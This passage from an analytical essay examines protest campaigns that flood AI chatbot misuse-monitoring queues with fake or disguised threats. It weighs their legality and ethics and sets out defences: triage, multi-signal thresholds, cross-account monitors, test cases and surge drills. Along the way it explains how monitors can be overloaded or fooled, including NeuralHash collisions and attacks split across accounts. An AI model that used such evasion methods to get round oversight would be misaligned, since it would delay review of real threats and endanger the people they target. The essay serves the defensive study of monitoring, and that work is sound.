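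Organisers would have to consider these risks for the whole group. If the police visited only one in 1,000 of the 100,000 protesters in the example, that would be 100 people. Many of them might be young, since the survey of protest against technology companies found that younger adults were more likely to take part.

### False threats, broken terms and disruption in law

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would see the words as a threat. An obvious joke should be fairly safe under this standard, but a protester who worked hard to make a message convincing would make the prosecutors' case easier to prove. A separate federal law punishes hoaxes about certain serious attacks when people could reasonably believe them.

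The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends a reader to fear that it will be carried out, or is reckless about this. Jokes have some protection, but sometimes only after a conviction. Paul Chambers, who joked on Twitter in 2010 about blowing up an airport, waited more than two years for the High Court to quash his conviction. In the European Union, threats are mainly a matter for national law. Germany, for example, punishes people who knowingly pretend that a serious crime is about to happen, if this is likely to disturb the public peace.

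Breaking a chatbot's terms of use is generally a matter of contract, and the company usually responds by closing the account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court narrowed the main federal computer-crime law, which makes it harder to treat someone as a criminal for misusing access they were allowed to have.

Deliberate disruption is riskier. In 2011 a US appeals court let the builder Pulte Homes sue a union under the same law after the union's supporters flooded the company with phone calls and emails. In England, the High Court ruled in 2006 that a teenager who sent his former employer about five million emails could not rely on the firm's general willingness to receive email. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional interference with information systems. In 2006 a German court acquitted an activist who had called on people to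 overload Lufthansa's website in protest at deportation flights, but Germany broadened its computer sabotage law the following year.

None of these cases involved a queue of conversations awaiting human review. An AI company's computers might keep working normally while its reviewers fell behind, so it is unclear whether a court would treat a noise campaign as interference with a computer system. Organisers and people who distributed automated tools would probably face more legal risk than someone who typed a single message.

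### Harm to people outside the protest

Participants can accept these risks for themselves, but a successful campaign would also endanger people who had no say in it. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described waiting in her gym's car park with flowers and a gun. According to Huxiu, OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with text messages he had sent to the woman.

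He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he did not own any guns (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*), so nobody can be sure what he would have done. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), OpenAI's report "plausibly prevented harm". In the flooding example, a new threat waits about two weeks if reviewers read the oldest flags first. That would have used up about half the time before the analyst's deadline, even if he had set it on the first day of the month.

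A campaign could also make a company more cautious, so that it flags more people who discuss violence for good reasons, such as novelists, defence lawyers and victims of abuse. Lurye reports, for example, that the school monitoring tool Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the schools of Lawrence, Kansas, in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 false alarms came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. Some of those children may have needed urgent help, but a lawyer quoted in the article said that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

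Fake threats in another person's name are the most dangerous kind. Laufer and Grupen warn that swatting can end in death when the police use force. In Wichita, Kansas, in 2017, an officer shot a man dead after a hoax call. Using someone else's account takes little skill. An 11-year-old in Volusia County allegedly used another student's school account to send shooting threats to seven teachers, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *3 Volusia County students, ages 11-13, arrested for alleged school shooting threats*. During a noise campaign, a malicious person could send threats from someone else's chatbot account and let the owner take the blame, and the owner's denial might be mistaken for a protester's excuse.

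### Brunton and Nissenbaum's tests

Brunton and Nissenbaum ask anyone who builds an obfuscating tool whether its aims are laudable and whether an alternative could achieve them with fewer drawbacks, as Howe and Nissenbaum explain in their paper on AdNauseam. The builder also has to answer the usual charges against obfuscation: dishonesty, waste, free riding and damage to the system's data.

The protesters' aims could easily pass the first test. Anyone who wants to use a leading chatbot has to accept its monitoring, and an employer may have made the choice for them. The company writes the rules, decides who has broken them and chooses whether to call the police. Users can't see whether they have been flagged or find out how often the detector is wrong. US law lets companies disclose users' data voluntarily in an emergency, but Huxiu points out that the law doesn't set specific safety standards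 for companies.

Protesters could also argue that they have no other effective way to object. OpenAI left almost all of CCDH's test complaints unanswered, and the backlash of August 2025 did not stop the company from making more referrals. Users can't vote its managers out. Leaving the service protects only the person who leaves, whereas Howe and Nissenbaum, following the political scientist Priscilla Regan, regard privacy as a collective good, like clean air. If fear of monitoring stops people from reading about terrorism or asking for help, everyone loses something. And if monitoring leads to armed police being sent to harmless people, disrupting it could prevent some harm as well as cause it.

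These are serious arguments for changing how companies monitor their users, and some would justify a disruptive protest. They are weaker as a defence of disguised noise, as the usual charges show.

AdNauseam is dishonest in the sense that its clicks on advertisements don't reflect any interest in them. Its developers distinguish this from click fraud because nobody does it to make money. Protesters who write fake threats wouldn't profit either, but they would deceive a person who has to decide whether somebody's life is in danger. Recognisable noise is mostly not deceptive, since nobody is supposed to believe it.

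Howe and Nissenbaum answer the objection about waste by arguing that advertisers and trackers use vast amounts of bandwidth themselves. That is a good answer for bandwidth, but a noise campaign wastes the time of a small team that also reads real threats, and the company can't train new reviewers quickly.

The accusation of free riding is the least convincing. Critics say that people who block advertisements enjoy websites at the expense of those who let companies track them. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that this criticism assumes trackers are entitled to the data. Participants in a noise campaign would still pay for their subscriptions, and they would take personal risks for a change that would also benefit other users.

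The hardest objection to answer is that these campaigns damage the data. Inaccurate advertising profiles mainly hurt the companies that use them, but misuse monitoring protects people who may never have used a chatbot, such as the analyst's former girlfriend. Protesters can't consent to the extra danger on behalf of those people.

The second test, whether there is a less costly alternative, is harder to settle. Howe and Nissenbaum suggest that obfuscation may be more legitimate against online advertising than against search engines, because people can switch to a search engine that doesn't track them. Similarly, some chatbot users can run a model on their own computer, where no company reads the conversation, but this takes suitable equipment and some technical skill. Smart considers regulation a better answer to surveillance in many cases, though users may wait years for it. Boycotts sometimes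 work faster. The #deleteUber campaign led Uber to apologise and set aside money for drivers affected by a change in immigration policy, but Li and colleagues call its success an outlier.

None of these alternatives is sure to work, but disguised noise has no record of success against AI monitoring either, and it puts more people in danger. That makes it very hard to justify against a monitor meant to detect planned violence. Recognisable noise is much easier to justify, especially if participants announce what they are doing, but it is also the easiest for software to remove.

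The judgement could change if the monitor had a different purpose. Laufer and Grupen call some obfuscation "legitimate misuse" and argue that the right response to a reporting system depends on its social context. If an AI company started to report users for their political opinions or immigration status, protesters would have a much stronger case for jamming that reporting. But if the same reviewers also handled death threats, the campaign would delay the response to those too.

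## Detection that keeps working during a flood

In the flooding example, reviewers find 6 of the 90 flagged real cases without triage and 86 with an excellent triage step, so much of the damage depends on choices the company can make before a protest starts. But each choice either lets more real cases go undetected, slows reviewers down, or exposes more of people's conversations to inspection.

### Judging whole conversations and accounts

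Keyword searches are the easiest detectors to flood. German intelligence's search terms matched millions of irrelevant emails even without a protest. A detector that reads the whole conversation can use context to dismiss many alarming words, and the account's history gives it more evidence.

A user's chat history from before a campaign is particularly useful because protesters can't change it. But a person planning violence for the first time may have an equally harmless history. The company could therefore use history to move a conversation up or down the queue, but not to dismiss a specific threat. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the software and sometimes a reviewer will look through months of unrelated chats to interpret one message.

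### Requiring several signals

The NSA had trouble with the hacked Yahoo account because its system treated a connection with one watched address as enough reason to collect a message. If it had required a second sign of relevance, it would probably have ignored most of the spam. Similarly, an AI company could send a conversation to a reviewer only after two or three signals, such as a high classifier score, a worrying change in the account's behaviour and a report from another user.

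Each extra requirement loses some real cases, as with two checks in a row. If three independent signals each catch 90% of real cases, only 73% will trigger all three. The company can reduce the loss by sending anything that looks like an imminent attack straight to a reviewer, but well-disguised noise would reach the reviewer the same way.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Apple once designed a system with several of these protections, to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple (2021) described how it would work:

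1. The phone would reduce each photo to a fingerprint, using a program called NeuralHash, and compare it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. NeuralHash was meant to recognise an image even after somebody had cropped or resized it.
2. Encryption would prevent Apple from reading the results, or even counting the matches, until an account had about 30 of them.
3. Apple's servers would then check small copies of the matching photos with a second, independent fingerprint.
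4. Human reviewers would look at the copies. If they confirmed the abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The threshold of 30 matches protected people from being flagged by accident. When Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million harmless photos, it found three false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million. That is about 33 times higher than the rate in the test, although Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. At the assumed rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match but practically no chance of 30. Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion.

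This calculation doesn't cover deliberate false matches, because someone who can make one can make 30. Apple added the second fingerprint for that reason. Within months, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, altered 10,000 harmless images and got NeuralHash to confuse about 90% of them with unrelated pictures. They warned that people could use such images to frame innocent users, or spread them across many devices to overload the system with false alarms. They tested NeuralHash, which was already on people's computers, but not the second fingerprint, which would have been checked on Apple's servers.

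A chatbot company has an advantage here because it can keep all its detectors on its own servers, where protesters can't examine them. A threshold of 30 suits misuse that people repeat, such as sending hundreds of fraudulent messages, but it would be a poor choice for threats of violence, since someone may describe a plan only once. Even in Apple's plan, someone with 20 known abuse images would have escaped review.

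Public objections stopped Apple's plan to scan iPhones for child abuse material before a flood could test it. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, a month after announcing it, because of feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, according to DW's *US: Apple delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool* (2021). Matthew Green, a cryptographer who had warned that people could use false matches to frame others, supported the delay, saying, "You need to build support before you launch something like this." Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and said, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data".

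Apple gave fuller reasons after a child safety group, Heat Initiative, complained that it had "quietly killed" the plan. Apple (2023) replied that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands for other searches, such as for political or religious material. It also mentioned parents on other platforms who had got into trouble over ordinary pictures of their babies. In *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), TidBITS suspected that people inside the company had disagreed, and that the criticism had strengthened the plan's opponents.

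Careful protection against false alarms therefore did not make Apple's scanning acceptable. Dropping it left Apple open to the opposite complaint, that it was doing too little. In July 2026 a US judge dismissed a lawsuit over abuse material on iCloud and said that lawmakers should be the ones to protect children, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

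### Grouping messages and searching inside the group

Organisers often give everyone the same words to send, as they did on Jam Echelon Day. If the company groups near-identical messages, a reviewer can assess thousands of copies together. Grouping would also have helped with the VOICE logs, where Laufer and Grupen found that many pranks formed recognisable topics of their own. But a wrong decision about a group applies to every message in it.

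The company should not discard a whole group, even if nearly everyone in it is harmless, because one participant may really be planning an attack. Someone else may have joined the protest as cover, or may have used similar words without having heard of it.

Suppose that 10 real cases are hidden among 300,000 flagged messages and reviewers read 3,000 at random. Each real case has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

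1 − (1 − 3,000 ÷ 300,000)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

| Messages read at random | Chance of at least one real case | Average number of real cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 60,000 | 89% | 2 |
| 150,000 | 99.9% | 5 |

Reading 20,000 messages would take up the reviewers' whole day and still miss more than nine of the ten real cases on average.

A random sample is much better for estimating what share of the group is protest. If 2,910 of the 3,000 messages are protest messages, the share in the whole group is very probably between 96% and 98%. But if the sample contains no real cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one message in 1,000 is a real case, which would still allow for nearly 300 in the group.

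To find the dangerous messages, the company needs a second score that ranks the messages in the group by how likely each user is to mean what they wrote. The score should use evidence other than the wording used to group the messages, such as what the user was doing before the protest began. If it placed eight of the ten real cases in the top 1%, reviewers would find all eight by reading 3,000 messages. If disguised noise made the score less accurate and only two were in the top 1%, reviewers would still find 20 times as many as they would expect to find by reading the same number at random.

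A second score is hard to develop because companies have few confirmed threats to test it on. Reviewers should keep reading a small random sample of the low-scoring messages, in case the score misses some kinds of threats.

### A separate queue with limits for each account

Crime victims who called the VOICE hotline had to wait in the same queue as people reporting space aliens in protest. An AI company could avoid this by moving suspected protest messages into a separate queue. OpenAI already lets its reviewers give a flagged case lower priority instead of dismissing it.

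In the flooding example, the excellent triage step removes about 297,000 protest messages but also four or five real cases. If it moved them all to a second queue instead, nothing would be permanently lost. The reviewers would have 13,086 conversations in the main queue and time for about 6,900 more. Reading the second queue at random would cover only 2% of it and probably find none of the real cases, so reviewers would have to use the second score to decide what to read first.

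Messages in a separate queue can easily sit unreviewed until they are deleted. The company should reserve some reviews for that queue every day and set a maximum wait for its highest-scoring messages. This takes reviewers away from the main queue, where most of the real cases are.

The company can also limit how much of a queue one account can fill, which would remove much of the advantage of automated tools. If each account had only one place in the queue, further messages would update the existing case instead of adding new ones.

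The reviewer should see the account's most worrying message as well as its latest. If the system showed only the first message, someone could post an obvious joke and then a real threat that the reviewer would miss. The limit on each account should apply only to the review queue, so that the software still reads every message. The limit won't stop organisers from opening more accounts, and it could cause mistakes when several family members share an account.

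### Comparing activity across accounts

Companies could also look for patterns that no single account reveals. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and spread them over many accounts. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score, groups it with similar requests from other users, and removes exact duplicates. When a group contains several moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

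The researchers planted known attacks in ordinary traffic, mostly from coding and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
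| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helped in both settings and slowed only about 1% of requests. But when the number of harmless conversations grew tenfold, the monitor had to refuse a larger share of them to keep catching about 85% of attacks, so false alarms rose at least 14-fold. A noise campaign would probably be harder to handle, because the harmless users in this test weren't trying to look suspicious.

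Six people who spent two months attacking the monitor also found that ambiguous examples stayed in a group's memory for too long and caused false alarms about later requests. Brown and colleagues responded by ranking the examples and removing duplicates. A protest could leave thousands of ambiguous examples behind, so a company should also make them expire.

Coordination alone is poor evidence of misuse. *Clio* describes how Anthropic used the tool to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were trying to abuse its service, but many harmless people also do similar things at the same time. A class of students with the same assignment might look just as coordinated. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) concerns attempts to copy an AI model by asking it many questions. In that paper, a detector flagged harmless testing 97% of the time when it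 was spread over ten accounts and 42% of the time when it came from three.

A company can reduce this problem by checking for a disturbance before it looks at anyone's identity. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proposes such a method for fake ratings and similar manipulation. The software compares the overall pattern of ratings with a reference pattern and subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. It finalizes this result before it identifies which accounts took part.

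In one test, when accounts were rarely reused, their scores identified manipulators no better than guessing, which is 0.5 on a standard measure of accuracy. That measure rose to about 0.8 as the same accounts appeared more often. An AI company could use a similar method to notice an unusual mix of flags during a protest. The method would have trouble identifying people who joined in only once, so the company shouldn't ban them because of the overall disturbance.

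### Studying a surge without reading everyone's chats

Summaries of many conversations could help a company understand a surge while its staff read fewer individual conversations. In Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), Claude answers fixed questions about each conversation in a sample, and the tool groups similar answers and describes each group. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

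This approach is much better at describing a protest than at finding a threat. Anthropic's recent studies with outside researchers used samples of about 250,000 conversations. In the flooding example, a sample of that size from the day of the protest would contain roughly 1,250 protest messages and probably none of the 100 dangerous conversations. Even if it contained one, the minimum group size could remove it.

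The summaries can also make a protest look worse than it is. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the tool's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, so Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". These mistakes are hard to catch because researchers can't read the underlying conversations (Anthropic, 2026). When a study reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the summarised data to its Safeguards team.

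Several tests suggest that summaries can protect privacy fairly well but lose detail in doing so. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from Anthropic's published groups and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how many groups of conversations can be lost when the minimum group size is raised. Mehta planted traceable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. Summaries that quoted examples leaked a string from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and automatically removing personal details stopped the leaks but also eliminated 22 of the 54 groups.

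Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee of privacy, can remove even more detail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to summaries of chatbot use. The protected summaries covered about 72% of the topics in unprotected ones under the weakest privacy setting and about 8% under the strictest, where the number of groups fell from around 3,700 to 300. A company could use such summaries to tell the public how large a protest was, but it would need another way to find individual threats.

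### Keeping protest messages out of training

When a flood begins, the company should stop adding newly flagged conversations to its training data, so that it doesn't train the next classifier to miss real threats.

The company can store conversations from the surge separately until reviewers have properly labelled a sample, with two people independently checking each doubtful one. Some of the labelled conversations would be useful for testing the next classifier, even if the company never trained on them. The company should also exclude the surge when it calculates normal flag rates, or its alarm threshold might drift upwards.

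Holding data back from training leaves the company with an older classifier, which would take longer to learn to detect a new kind of fraud that appeared during the protest. A long campaign would make this worse, so the company would eventually have to release some of the stored data for training before the protest ended.

### Test cases and a surge drill

A company can estimate how many threats its reviewers miss during a flood by planting realistic test cases among the flagged conversations and checking how many the reviewers find. The reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which conversations are tests. Each test case should carry a hidden label so that no one reports it to the police or uses it for training.

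A handful of test cases is too few to measure recall precisely. If reviewers find 18 out of 20, their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If they find 180 out of 200, the range narrows to 85–94%. At five minutes each, reviewing 200 cases takes about 17 hours, or 1% of a day's capacity in the flooding example. The test will overestimate recall if its cases are easier to recognise than real threats.

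A company should test these measures before a protest happens. It could run a drill on a copy of its review system, with test cases hidden among volunteers' fake protest messages. The real queue should keep its usual staff throughout, so that the drill doesn't delay real reviews.

The drill should measure delay as well as recall, because a correct decision can come too late. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if it first flags an AI agent between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. In their tests, when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, this window was typically ten messages long, and monitors that were good at detecting such tasks overall were poor at flagging them in time. For threats of violence, the window may be days or weeks. The company could give every test case a deadline and count it as found only if a reviewer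 recognises it by then.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Stage | Test cases left |
|---|---|
| Planted | 200 |
| Flagged by the detector | 180 |
| Kept by triage | 170 |
| Opened before the deadline | 140 |
| Recognised as real | 126 |

The company would have found 63% of the cases in time. Delay caused the largest loss, 30 cases, so the company would gain more from extra reviewers or better ordering of cases than from a more sensitive detector. Repeating the drill with more noise and better disguises would show roughly when the system starts to fail.

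It could then decide in advance when to take emergency measures, such as opening the second queue, calling in extra reviewers and stopping the flow of data into training. In the flooding example, the normal queue is about 10,000 conversations and reviewers can read 20,000, so a trigger at 15,000 would leave some time to prepare. A second trigger should cover long waits among the highest-priority cases, because a small amount of disguised noise might delay those cases without making the queue much longer.

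A surge in alarming conversations can also follow a violent event in the news. OpenAI notes that people bring their fear and anger about such events to ChatGPT, and after a mass shooting, some of the conversations could come from people who want to imitate the attack. Staff should therefore look at a sample before they move anything to the protest queue.

Each emergency measure also needs an end date. Otherwise it could last for years, like the supposedly temporary exception in the study of cyberattack detection rules. For example, the measures could end once waiting times have been normal for two days, or after a week at the latest unless a named manager renews them. Before the company closes the second queue, reviewers should recheck its highest-scoring messages, and the alarm threshold should return to its old setting unless new tests justify a change.

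## Rules and safeguards that give people less reason to jam the system

Besides preparing for a flood of protest messages, a company can give people fewer reasons to send them, and even partial success would help. In the flooding example, reviewers find 43 of the 90 flagged real cases when triage removes 90% of the noise. They would find about 69 if only half as many people joined the protest. Without triage, halving the protest would raise the total only from 6 to 11, so fair rules can't make up for a poor detector.

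### Whether fair treatment makes people cooperate

Research on procedural fairness examines how people respond to the way an authority makes decisions, rather than to the decisions themselves. The psychologist Tom Tyler based *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see their authority as legitimate. People who saw it as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and legitimacy made more difference than fear of getting caught.

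Some studies of online communities have found similar results. In 2019 J. Nathan Matias published a randomised experiment on 2,190 discussions in a science forum with 13 million subscribers. Announcing the rules in a notice made newcomers over 8 percentage points more likely to follow them and increased their participation by 70% on average.

Explaining a decision afterwards seems to help too. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% thought the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. In a study of 32 million Reddit posts, Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that people who got an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as explanations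 from people, which matters to a company that may have to send 100,000 of them. But moderators may have explained removals mainly to users who seemed willing to learn, which would make explanations look more effective than they are.

Police experiments with fairer treatment have given mixed results. In Queensland, officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the test and invited drivers' views, and those drivers rated the police as fairer. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, trust in the police did not improve and drivers' satisfaction with the officers fell. The Scottish researchers later found that officers had resented the way their managers introduced the experiment, so a company that gives overworked reviewers a polite script may not get the results it wants. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded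 that there was not yet convincing evidence that fairer treatment causes people to obey the law more.

None of these studies tested people who were trying to disrupt the rules on principle. An explanation can teach someone who breaks a forum's rules by mistake, but a protester may already understand the rule and still object to it. Apple published error targets and promised human review for its photo-scanning plan, but objections still stopped it.

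People may also accept a bad rule because the procedure behind it seems fair. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Students who could give their opinion only after the experimenter had decided still rated the procedure as fairer than students who had no say did. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and legal scholar, called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" for this kind of reason. An AI company could open a comments page, ignore every comment and still get some credit for listening. Outsiders should therefore look for evidence that complaints change something, such as reversed bans or dropped rules.

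### A narrow purpose and few readers

People have less reason to fear a monitor if they know what it looks for. OpenAI's usage policies, as OpenAI summarises them, may prohibit threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, destruction of property, attempts to get round its safeguards and "illicit activity". "Illicit activity" could cover anything from money laundering to a question about growing cannabis. A user can't tell from such a list which subjects merely make the chatbot refuse, which lead a person to read the conversation and which could lead to a call to the police.

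A better list would separate these consequences. It might reserve human review for a few serious harms and police referrals for credible threats to people's safety. The company can stay flexible about how much evidence a referral needs, but it should keep the list of harms fixed and announce any addition in advance.

OpenAI says its misuse reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. Its *Europe Terms of Use* also state that the company uses human review to find violations. Few readers would guess from this that contractors also read chats to rate the chatbot's answers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the news site 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users about this, the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a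 help page. The contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. One plain notice covering both kinds of review would at least help users who are angry about one of them direct their anger at the team responsible.

Time limits on stored data also matter. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Two years may be justified for a confirmed fraudster, but it is hard to see why a joke whose flag was dismissed should stay on file that long. A company could delete dismissed flags after a month or two and keep the evidence behind a ban until the appeal deadline has passed. Any conversations it keeps to correct its training data after a flood also need a deletion date.

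The company should also decide what to send the police. In the Brazilian case, the defence lawyer complained that OpenAI had passed on the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Sending both sides of the relevant exchange reveals slightly more, but without the replies an investigator can't tell whether a user was planning something or playing along with a story. The company shouldn't send unrelated chats unless the police obtain a legal order for them.

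### Notice, appeals and outside review

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would tell users when its AI rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Public complaints led to this change, without anyone flooding a review queue.

OpenAI makes a weaker promise, saying on its content moderation page that it "may notify" users of a decision and the reasons for it. In practice, it usually starts with a milder step than a ban. OpenAI said in its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act that software tracks each account's violations and automatically warns the user that the account may be closed. People whose accounts OpenAI closes can generally appeal to a human reviewer.

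Some users doubt that a human reviews their case. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a cybersecurity recruiter says OpenAI closed their account after they pasted in the résumés of people who test computer systems by attacking them. The recruiter appealed and got a form letter, which they took to be automatic. The story is unconfirmed, but a reply that mentioned the résumés would have shown that someone had read them.

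Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for appeals. The table combines Anthropic's February 2025 figures with those from August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

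The low success rate of appeals could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the company is reluctant to reverse its decisions. Only 3% to 5% of banned users appealed, perhaps because many of the accounts were fake. Anthropic reported in July that bans rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the previous total. The totals now explicitly include people who broke the rules on which countries Claude serves, so they are a poor measure of how many users Anthropic caught planning harm.

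An outside auditor could measure wrongful bans without waiting for appeals. If the auditor reviewed 400 randomly chosen bans and judged 20 to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. At 5%, the 1.45 million bans of late 2025 would include more than 70,000 mistakes, compared with the 1,700 that Anthropic overturned. The auditor should also sample dismissed flags, since no one appeals those.

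Independent appeals have already been tried on social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes with platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. When the centre could view the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. This suggests that some internal reviews miss many mistakes, though it doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong, because people who complain aren't typical users.

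The centre worked much less well for people who had lost their accounts. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. It decided about a third of those in the user's favour. Where it lacked the content, it usually ruled for the user by default because the platform had sent nothing. Its rulings aren't binding, and decisions took 65 days on average. For outside appeals to help suspended users, an AI company would have to preserve the flagged conversation, hand it over with the user's permission, and agree to restore the account if it lost the appeal.

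### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised to publish its Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will describe policy changes and how OpenAI trains its systems to find and respond to violence, and it will include anonymised examples. OpenAI also promises "meaningful findings" but, as Rijo points out, the company will decide what is meaningful. It has not promised to publish account bans, automatically ended chats or referrals by country.

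Examples alone won't reassure many critics, since a company will choose cases in which it did well. A useful report would give the number of flags, bans and successful appeals, the share of flags that reviewers dismissed, and an estimate of the threats the company's detectors missed. It would also say how many referrals led to a police visit, a criminal charge or no action. The police don't always tell the company what happened, so the report should list unknown outcomes separately.

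Companies need to define their enforcement figures as carefully as they count them. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company's EU figures for 2025 count warnings as suspensions and may include several actions against a single piece of content. Someone who read only the totals could think OpenAI was suspending far more people than it was. The figures appear in separate data files, and No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign about lost accounts, complains that OpenAI has no single public table of lockouts and appeals like Anthropic's. OpenAI could easily resolve that complaint by publishing one.

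### What EU law requires, and of which services

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in chatbot conversations if the company offers the service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company needs a legal basis for monitoring, must limit the data to what its stated purpose requires, and can't keep identifiable data longer than necessary. It must also tell users who will receive their data. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. The case concerned an EU agency, which follows a separate regulation with very similar wording.

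The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. An automatic police referral would very likely count, but a short account suspension probably wouldn't. A permanent ban might count, depending on how much the user relied on the account. National laws can limit some of these rights to prevent or investigate crime, so a company may not have to tell a suspect that it has contacted the police.

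The Digital Services Act (DSA) fits chatbots less well. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

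By January 2027 OpenAI must start to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to public security, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will also face independent audits and requests for data from outside researchers. If it breaks the rules, it risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

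It is unclear how far any of this applies to ordinary conversations. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) describes a user who asks for the names of local election candidates, which the act should cover, and then discusses whom to vote for, which it may not. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could qualify as one. If the Commission agreed, auditors might be able to examine the misuse monitor too. The first large platforms published their audits about 15 months after the rules began to apply to them. On that schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would be published in spring 2028.

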